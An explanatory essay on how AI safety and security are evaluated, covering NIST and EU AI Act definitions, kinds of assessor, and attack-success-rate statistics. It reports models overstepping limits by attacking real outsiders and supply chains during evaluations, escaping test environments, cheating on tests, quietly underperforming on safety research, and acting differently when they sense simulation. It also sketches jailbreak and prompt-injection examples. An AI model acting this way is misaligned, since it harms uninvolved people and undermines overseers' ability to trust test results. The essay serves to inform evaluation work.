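# Evaluating the safety, security and resilience of AI systems: what is measured and who does the measuring

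## What an AI evaluation measures and who carries it out

An AI evaluation is a planned test or review that yields evidence about a stated property of an AI system, such as how well it can break into a computer network or how often it refuses to help someone do this. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations look for dangerous abilities, and some look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. Others mainly examine a company's safety procedures rather than its software. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, hold it back or add protections first.

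The result of an AI evaluation depends on the people who run it as well as on the system. They choose the questions, decide how hard to test the system, judge the answers and decide what to publish, and they may work for the company whose product is being tested. Readers deciding how far to trust a result therefore need to know both what the test measured and who ran it.

### The working vocabulary

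A *model*, such as OpenAI's Astra, is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A *system* is the model together with its filters, tools, standing instructions and monitoring. For example, a bank's help assistant may consist of a model rented from a developer, instructions about tone and topics, access to account records, and a filter that blocks any reply containing a card number. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system more broadly as any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions towards given objectives, which includes credit-scoring programs as well as chatbots.

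Testers need to know whether they are testing a model alone or a finished system. A model alone may answer a question that the finished system would block, and it may manage some tasks only when connected to web search. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, lists new tools, extra training for a specialist field and support for longer inputs among the changes that could justify retesting after release.

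A *safeguard* is anything a developer adds to stop or limit harm, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with growing a pathogen, or banning the accounts of users who keep asking. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. For example, a model that refuses a direct request for a nerve agent recipe might provide it when a user asks for a scene in which a chemistry teacher dictates the recipe.

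In a *prompt injection*, the attacker slips instructions into text that the system reads, and the system follows them. For example, an assistant that summarises web pages might open one containing instructions to forward the user's email, hidden in white type on a white background, and forward the email. The victim here is the user, who in a jailbreak is normally the attacker. NIST (2025) published a taxonomy and glossary of such attacks. The OECD's summary of that work lists both direct prompt injection, where the attacker types the text in, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants it in a page or file. Writers use these terms loosely, and some count jailbreaks as direct prompt injection.

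The terminology is still changing. NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. It focuses on attacks against agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on their own). The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". An executive order required US agencies to make that change, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Only the label has changed, and "SI systems" in recent NIST documents are the same systems as before.

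*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures. For example, a virologist might spend two days trying to get laboratory advice out of a chatbot. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way so that models can be compared. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of hard multiple-choice science questions. An *audit* is a review of whether a company or system meets stated requirements, typically based on documents and interviews as well as tests. An auditor might check a company's log to see whether its staff investigate every misuse alert within a day, as the company claims.

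### The target and the score

The *measurement target* is the property an evaluator wants to know about. It is easy to confuse with the *score*, which is the number the test produces.

The AI Security Institute relies heavily on "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model with tools has to find a "flag" inside a target computer system. Scoring is automatic, since the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The worry is that someone will use the model to attack a hospital or a power company, but real targets like these may have an administrator who notices the intruder, or no way in at all. The Institute's testers also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

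Construct validity is statisticians' term for the match between a test and what it is meant to measure. In *Measure*, a guide to the measurement part of its framework, NIST warns that unless evaluators check this match, confounding variables and spurious correlations may go undetected. Evaluators of dangerous abilities often have to use a stand-in, because directly testing whether a model can help cause mass harm would itself be dangerous. The AI Security Institute therefore starts from a description of how the harm would come about and builds the test to fit. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and testers can take them from recorded conversations with such people.

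Evaluation methods that come closer to measuring their target cost more. In the cheapest method, a program asks a model many questions and a second model grades the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), credits this method with scale and consistency across models. The AI Security Institute has experts write the grading rubrics and calibrates the automatic graders against human ones, but it still advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, because they don't reflect how people use the systems. NIST also acknowledges, in its preliminary guidance on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2), that they cannot meet every evaluation goal.

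Red teaming examines a system in more depth than automated tests do, although the Institute's experts usually try each scenario only once. Uplift studies measure most directly how much a system helps people. Researchers give some people the AI system and others an existing tool, such as internet search, and compare how well they do on a task. The Institute planned to run automated tests first, which take one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the early results looked worrying, it would move on to full red teaming and uplift studies, which can take several weeks. When the Institute described this plan, before it took its present name in February 2025, how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones was still an open question.

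The score can be too low if the testers did not try hard enough, with better prompts, extra training or supporting software, to bring out what the model can do. It can be too high if they tuned their methods on the tasks they later used for the test, so the Institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing. The score is also statistically uncertain because it is based on a limited set of questions. In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases this method estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, though the method does not show whether the questions were the right ones.

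### Three items in the NIST framework

The NIST framework is the best-known official text on what AI evaluations measure and who carries them out. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Three items under "measure" directly concern safety and security testing.

An organisation that follows MEASURE 2.6, the item on safety, regularly evaluates its system for safety risks. It demonstrates that the system is safe to deploy, that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that the system can fail safely, especially when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. The measurements cover reliability, robustness, live monitoring and response times to failures. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so two companies could get the same result from the same test and reach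 opposite conclusions, with both complying with the item's wording.

Under NIST's MEASURE 2.7, an organisation evaluates and documents both the security and the resilience of an AI system, roughly its ability to withstand attacks and to recover from those that succeed. NIST's suggested measures include the time an attacker needs to bypass a protection, the length of outages and the rate of anomalous events.

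Safety and security need separate items because a system can pass one and fail the other. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, also separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended action. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a two-part guide to incident response based on this distinction.

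In MEASURE 1.3, NIST asks organisations to involve in their regular assessments in-house experts who were not the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors". Organisations should also consult users, outside specialists and affected communities as far as their risk tolerance makes that necessary. Because of the "and/or", a company can meet the item entirely with its own staff, provided they sit in a different team from the one that built the product. NIST also suggests checking that testers have enough independence and resources, and mentions in its notes to the safety item that independent auditors may bring a useful outside view, but these are suggestions attached to a voluntary document.

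NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The three items mention none of those subjects, although one suggestion under MEASURE 1.3, about a demographically diverse internal team, looks like a candidate for deletion. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department to keep the core structure while making "targeted modifications", as ABA Banking Journal reported in *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). NIST also announced a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a companion profile on critical infrastructure on its page *AI Risk Management Framework*. In August NIST's notice still listed a revised version as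 in progress. No public draft of the revision seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026, so the 2023 wording stands.

### The kinds of assessor

Companies do much of the testing of their own models. Their teams have the fullest access and can test early and often, but they work for the firm that wants to sell the product. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a report called a system card, which mentions evaluation results. According to NPR, these reports can be short on detail about how the testers reached those results.

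Government institutes also test AI systems. The AI Security Institute, which began building its evaluation team in November 2023, tests models before and after release and can draw on national-security information that private testers lack. It regards its results as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and it considered the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. The Biden administration founded the institute's American counterpart within NIST as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as FedScoop recounts in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, and since the autumn of 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also tests frontier models and their safeguards.

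Non-profits also evaluate AI systems, and several of them specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what models can do when they act on their own, and SecureBio tests their abilities in biology. Transluce is a research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs an industry body called the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research, which started as a non-profit in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who use or test them. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that lobbies for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

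Commercial firms that evaluate AI come from consulting, systems assurance or security assessment. They include Accenture, the largest; Schellman, an American cybersecurity assessor; and Adelard, a British consultancy whose co-founder Robin Bloomfield previously worked in nuclear safety. Academics also evaluate models, often without a contract with the developer.

These groups have different strengths, and their time and access matter as well as their independence from the company. An external evaluator with a week and a public login may learn less than an internal one with a month and the full logs.

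### Why outside assessment came to the fore in autumn 2026

Until 2026, developers mostly arranged outside testing privately with a handful of specialists. That year, a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers had not expected put pressure on the companies to let others check their work, and Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would use third-party evaluators more. In mid-September, Anthropic announced a partnership under which Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. NPR described the partnership as the first of its kind, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

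On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It runs to a single page, and it's not a law. Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, sets out its four layers:

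- The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into technical systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls from outside.
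- An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both.

The third layer requires an outside assessor, whereas internal experts alone can satisfy MEASURE 1.3. Its assessment is narrower than the one in MEASURE 2.6, however. The outside assessor checks whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, so a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed. Under MEASURE 2.6, it would still have to demonstrate that the system was safe.

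The accord also creates no common auditor and prescribes no single way of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. In *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*, ABP Live quotes Trump's praise for "tremendous self-policing". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

Assessors quickly noticed the gap. Desai (2026) discussed who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article that Fortune published on 6 November under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her firm stands to gain from stricter rules on who may provide it.

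## Safety, security, robustness and resilience as things to measure

Safety, security, robustness and resilience are different properties, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Two official texts, the NIST framework and Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, give evaluators a firmer basis for testing than everyday usage, but they categorize the properties differently.

### The NIST definitions

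Consider a program that reads hospital scans and ranks patients by urgency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the framework that defines its terms, takes most of its definitions from international standards. For the scan reader they work out like this:

- *Safe:* under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A scan reader that puts a patient with a brain haemorrhage at the bottom of the list is unsafe.
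- *Secure:* the system's protections prevent unauthorised access and use, and so preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. An outsider can't read the scans, alter the ranking or shut the service down.
- *Robust:* the system keeps up its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". It ranks patients just as well after the hospital buys a new scanner.
- *Resilient:* the system withstands unexpected adverse events, or keeps working through change and degrades "safely and gracefully" when it has to. If its server fails, the staff get a list of patients in order of arrival instead of a blank screen.

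The definition of safety applies under "defined conditions", which somebody has to define. If an evaluator found the scan reader safe for adult chest scans from two named machines, that finding would not cover children. NIST includes unanticipated uses under robustness, and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should minimize potential harm to people. Some of what most people would call safety therefore counts as robustness in the framework. NIST also warns that there can be a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. For example, a scan reader trained to cope with blurry images may do slightly worse on sharp ones.

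NIST describes resilience in two ways within a few lines. The broad description is in the list above, and the narrow one is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Evaluators need different measurements for the two, because a system that never goes down has no recovery time to measure. NIST also states that security includes resilience, although this fits a hacked server better than one that overheats in a heatwave. An evaluator who reports on security in NIST's sense should therefore have examined recovery from attacks as well as their prevention.

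### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the NIST framework, Article 15 is law. It applies only to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes programs for screening job applicants. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define these three terms. Readers have to infer their meaning from two of the Article's paragraphs.

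Paragraph 4 covers failures that don't involve an attacker. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, especially those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve robustness. Paragraph 5 covers attacks. Systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Such attacks include data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong.

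Article 15 refers to resilience against faults in paragraph 4 and against attacks in paragraph 5, rather than treating resilience as a separate property. The cause of a problem decides which paragraph applies, whereas NIST classifies problems by what happens to the system. Suppose the scan reader misses a tumour because of a few altered pixels. The case falls under paragraph 4 if a faulty cable altered them and under paragraph 5 if a fraudster did. In NIST's terms, both are failures of robustness, and the fraudster's is also a security failure. The distinction between faults and attacks matters for testers because adding random noise to scans tells them something about faulty cables but very little about fraudsters, who would look for the worst possible noise.

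Article 15 has no separate paragraph on safety, and the Act deals with risks to health and safety elsewhere, so a system could comply with the Article and still be unsafe. It is also open to interpretation whether the phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot, since that customer is allowed to log in. NIST's wording fits this case more easily because it covers unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access.

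Neither NIST's text nor Article 15 sets a figure that a system has to reach. NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Article 15 requires the makers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

### Capability, propensity and safeguard strength

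Much AI testing measures capability, propensity or safeguard strength rather than any of the four properties directly. *Capability* is what a model can do, *propensity* is what it tends to do, and *safeguard strength* is how much the surrounding system stops. For example, a locksmith can open a neighbour's front door but normally has no propensity to do so, and the neighbour's alarm is a safeguard in case he tries.

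The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a pure capability test on 1 December 2026. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, and told models to gain administrative control of part of it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the Institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the Institute intended.

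The two Astra models can take over a small, well-secured network that nobody is guarding, at least from a favourable starting point. The testers told them to do it, so the result is not evidence that they would do it unasked. The safeguards were also off, so the result does not show whether a criminal with an ordinary account could use the models to do the same.

In a propensity test, the testers put a model in a situation where it could do something harmful, without asking it to, and count how often it does. Asking the model what it would do takes much less work, but the answers can mislead. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the situation in a simulation. Models on long jobs periodically summarise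 their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding more and more evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the evaluation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. With 16 additions it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models say and what they do depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Even so, an evaluator who relied on interviews would have badly misjudged Mythos 5.

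Safeguard strength is a property of the whole system around a model. OpenAI describes its protections against cyber misuse as layers, which include refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), and later detection and disruption of abuse. Refusals are both a safeguard and part of the model, so they affect its measured propensity. A tester who switches off only the classifiers is still testing a model with refusal training, so "safeguards off" is too vague a description of a test unless the tester lists the layers.

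Harm usually occurs only when a model is able to do the damage, attempts it, either by itself or because a user asked, and the safeguards fail to stop it. A high capability score alone therefore doesn't make a system unsafe. A low score is more reassuring if it's accurate, but a model's propensities can raise or lower its capability scores. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Scores from such runs are too low. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate scores unless someone checks how the model reached its answer.

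### Hard cases for the definitions

A chatbot that refuses every request does very well on most safety tests, because it gives no dangerous advice and reveals no secrets. It also meets the literal definition of robustness, since its performance is zero in all circumstances. But it fails on validity, which means meeting the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST treats validity as the base for all the other properties. A hospital program that refused to rank patients would also fail on safety, because it would leave urgent patients waiting.

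A model that refuses every request also refuses every harmful one, so the refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the refusal rate on harmless ones. Refusal rates also don't measure capability. A model may still know the information it withholds, and anyone who stole the model and trained away its refusals would have that information.

**A filter that blocks almost every attack can still have a serious weakness.** Suppose a filter stops 9,999 of 10,000 attempts to get weapons advice. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is 0.01 per cent. But if the one successful attempt used a wording that works for almost any question, and the finder posts it on a forum, everyone who copies it gets through. Testers call this a universal jailbreak. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British science ministry,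 DSIT, describes it as a general way round a model's safety rules.

The filter was very robust when measured by average performance over many attempts. Its security was poor because one determined person could let everyone else bypass it. Its resilience depends on how quickly the company notices the forum post and blocks the wording. The average is a fair summary only for failures that don't spread, such as a lucky answer that nobody can reproduce. The ministry's December 2025 release states that every system the Institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, so this case is not unusual.

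An agent can attack outsiders while doing its job. In a July 2026 evaluation, AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI explains that the agents were authorised to attack only the simulated network, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use the internet. Mythos 5 targeted real people, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

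For a developer, this is a safety failure because its system put other people's property at risk. It is not a security failure in the sense of Article 15, which concerns attacks on the AI system, because here the system was the attacker and no unauthorised third party had interfered with it. For the people it attacked, it is a security matter whether the intruder was a criminal or a model trying to win a game. A company that counts only attacks on its own systems would not record the incident.

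The case also shows a weakness in the phrase "defined conditions". The developer could argue that the model was meant to stay inside a simulated network, and that its defined conditions therefore excluded the open internet. For agents, it makes more sense to define the conditions by what the system can reach than by where it is supposed to stay.

### What the Astra simulation measured

After incidents of this kind, AISI built a test for the behaviour and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on, so it can harm uninvolved people. The researchers used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the model under test faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge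 with a stated target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A second model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the response to every command, so no real person was at risk. Other language models graded the transcripts, and the researchers checked the grading by hand.

GPT-6 Astra attacked an out-of-scope target without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did so, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

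Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times. They don't state the total number of runs per model, but it would be about 500, or 450 without the ten scenarios they had set aside that provoked the behaviour most often in early testing. If 500 runs were independent, the margin of error for 29.2 per cent would be about 4 percentage points. But the five runs of each scenario are not independent, and if all five always turned out the same way, the margin would be about 9 points. The 23-point gap between Astra and Sol is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

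This test measures propensity, which is one part of assessing safety. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the Institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. The result therefore does not measure the strength of the safeguards, which Souly and colleagues think would likely have blocked much of the behaviour. It also does not measure Astra's security, since nobody attacked Astra, or resilience, since the test did not examine how anyone would detect an attack and recover from it.

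The 29 per cent figure is also a propensity under particular conditions. The model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which kinds of situation were likely to bring out the behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Astra's ordinary jobs would end in an attack. The rate depended heavily on the instructions, which named the parts of the network that were in scope. When the researchers added a sentence saying that everything else was out of scope, full attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but four runs still ended in an attack that they had plainly ruled out.

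In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. The reply was always an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as approval. The older models never asked, so a grader that checked only whether a model sought permission would have ranked Astra the most careful of the three.

Capability probably affects the figures too. Some runs stalled early in the attack until the budget ran out, so the researchers regard their rates as lower bounds. A weaker model is likely to stall more often, so part of the difference between Astra and its predecessors could come from skill rather than inclination.

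The main doubt about the test is *simulation awareness*, the possibility that a model behaves differently because it has noticed that its surroundings are artificial. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes gave their artificiality as a reason for attacking. Its reasoning was not always right, and it once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it thought the string had 63 characters. Souly and colleagues accept that simulation awareness may explain some of the attacks and perhaps some of the increase over Sol. They still find the behaviour worrying, because Astra also attacked targets that it had described earlier in the same run as probably real. Their argument is good, but the rate in a real network could be well below 29 per cent or above it, and the simulation can't show which.

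OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its system card for Astra reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra, or about 6 per 10,000 tasks, and 73 for Sol.

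Both results can be correct, because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI's simulation was based on its own staff's coding work, where there is seldom much to gain by attacking anyone, while AISI chose situations in which every legitimate route seemed to have failed. Astra may well be the better behaved of the two in routine work but the worse when it is stuck. A company that buys Astra for routine coding should therefore give more weight to OpenAI's figure, even though OpenAI was assessing its own product, unless it also plans to let Astra work unsupervised on hard security problems, for which AISI's figure is more relevant.

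### Model, system or company

In its simulation, AISI examined a model without some of the safeguards that customers get. Other evaluations examine a finished system or an entire company. Results from a smaller unit don't automatically hold for a larger one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for rigorous outside audits of AI companies, uses the term *abstraction error* for drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from a partial or simplified unit of analysis. This error has at least four forms.

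*Portfolio blindness* means judging a company by one of its models when it runs several. This matters because attackers, unlike assessors, can pick the company's weakest model. In the reconstructions by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked, while Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked frequently. An assessor who had tested only Opus 5.5 would have formed a misleadingly favourable view of Anthropic's models.

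*Configuration drift* happens when a system's settings move away from those the evaluators tested. In the Astra simulation, a single sentence about scope prevented most of the full attacks in the most provocative scenarios. An engineer who deleted such a sentence months later could undo that improvement without changing the model, and the test report would then describe a configuration no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

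*Safe parts in an unsafe assembly* is the form most familiar to engineers. In July 2025, US government testers at CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new security flaws and at first considered them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent itself. This attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. Neither the conventional flaws nor the hijacking had looked so serious separately, so a conventional security team and an AI team, each reporting on its own half, could both have passed the product.

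In the fourth form, *strong product security hides weak internal security*. A company may protect the version it sells with classifiers, account checks and monitoring while its staff use a copy that has few of these. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 began inside test environments. According to Help Net Security, the agents that breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration had left a third-party testing environment connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. No test of the products on sale would have revealed either problem. A thief who copies a model from the company's servers also gets it without the filters.

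### The case for assessing the whole company, and its cost

In each of these cases, the tests could be sound. The error is in drawing conclusions about something larger than the component tested, and more tests of that component would not correct it. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, including models it uses only internally. In their account, risk arises from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact. An auditor with this broader scope could ask for a list of every model in use, find out who is allowed to change the settings, and check whether the test servers are connected to the internet. The last check takes little effort, and its result would have been very useful in June 2026.

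The full programme is expensive. It requires interviews with staff and access to the inside of the models, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of decisions. Few assessors are expert in all of these, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia. Companies would have to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets under tight controls. The proposal has four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support, and the upper two are not yet feasible. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might well gain from a larger market for audits.

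A wider assessment can also be shallower. The field is small, and an assessor who spends a month on interviews and committee minutes has a month less to try to break the filter. The findings of a wider assessment are also harder to check. Another laboratory could repeat AISI's simulation and see whether it gets close to 29 per cent, but nobody can repeat a judgement about a company's safety culture in the same way.

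Brundage and colleagues think an individual audit can focus on one area, provided that the field as a whole covers all three components. So a two-week test of a filter need not also cover the test servers, as long as someone else checks them.

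## Attack success rate

The attack success rate, the share of attack trials that a judge counts as successful, is the most common measure in AI security testing. It depends heavily on the testers' choices as well as on the system under attack. In one experiment described below, changing the judge reduced the rate for the same attack from 96 per cent to 2.7 per cent.

### How testers arrive at the number

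Suppose a bank wants to know how easily outsiders can get its help assistant to reveal other customers' details. The testers begin with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what access, skill, time and money they have. In this example, the attacker has an ordinary account, no programming skill and one hour. The testers write a prompt set of, say, 1,000 requests for information the assistant should not reveal. They set an attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets at each request, and choose a judge, which may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model. If the attacker gets one try at each request and 120 succeed according to the judge, the attack success rate is 12 per cent.

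The name is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates give the share of goals that attackers achieved, rather than the share of attacks that worked. If the bank's testers made ten tries at each of 1,000 requests, they might record 300 successes, spread over 150 requests. That is 3 per cent of the tries and 15 per cent of the requests, and a careless report could call either figure the attack success rate.

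### What more attempts do to the rate

If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1 per cent, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates a success rate of 1 per cent for one attempt, about 60 per cent for 90 attempts and about 98 per cent for 400, although the system is equally strong in all three cases.

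The calculation changes if some prompts are more likely to succeed than others. If half the prompts for a second system have a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt and the other half can never succeed, the average per attempt is still 1 per cent.

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% |
| 400 | 98% | 50% |

Two systems can have the same attack success rate when each prompt is tried once, yet differ when prompts are repeated. An attacker who keeps trying might get almost everything they ask for from one system, but never more than half from the other.

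Real results often look more like the right-hand column. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If every case had the same 4.7 per cent chance on each attempt, the formula would give about 38 per cent within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100. The actual rates were lower, most likely because some cases were much harder to break than others.

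*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences between prompts to predict the attack success rate after many attempts. The researchers assume that the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of prompts that withstand N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many prompts are very hard to break. If α is 0.3, for example, every tenfold increase in attempts halves this share, so if half the prompts withstood 100 attempts, about a quarter would withstand 1,000.

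Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. But their curve always approaches 100 per cent, so it would give the wrong answer for a system on which some prompts never succeed. They also found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of attempts allowed. The attack that did worse with one attempt was ahead after 15.

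The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt. An adaptive attacker, who changes method after each refusal, may succeed sooner. But a company that bans accounts after a run of suspicious requests may end the attempts early.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They use the example of a clinical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40 per cent of patients on the old one are alive after three. Nobody can tell from these rates which drug is better, however many patients took part, because the rates estimate different quantities.

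They say a comparison is meaningful when two conditions are met. The underlying quantities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. Readers can't check either condition without knowing which attacks, goals and definition of success the testers had in mind, and many studies don't specify these.

One of their cases is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B-Chat, an old Meta model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of odd characters to a request, using a program to search for the string that works best. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The original researchers reported success rates of 31 per cent for GCG and 89 per cent for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that the latter was more effective.

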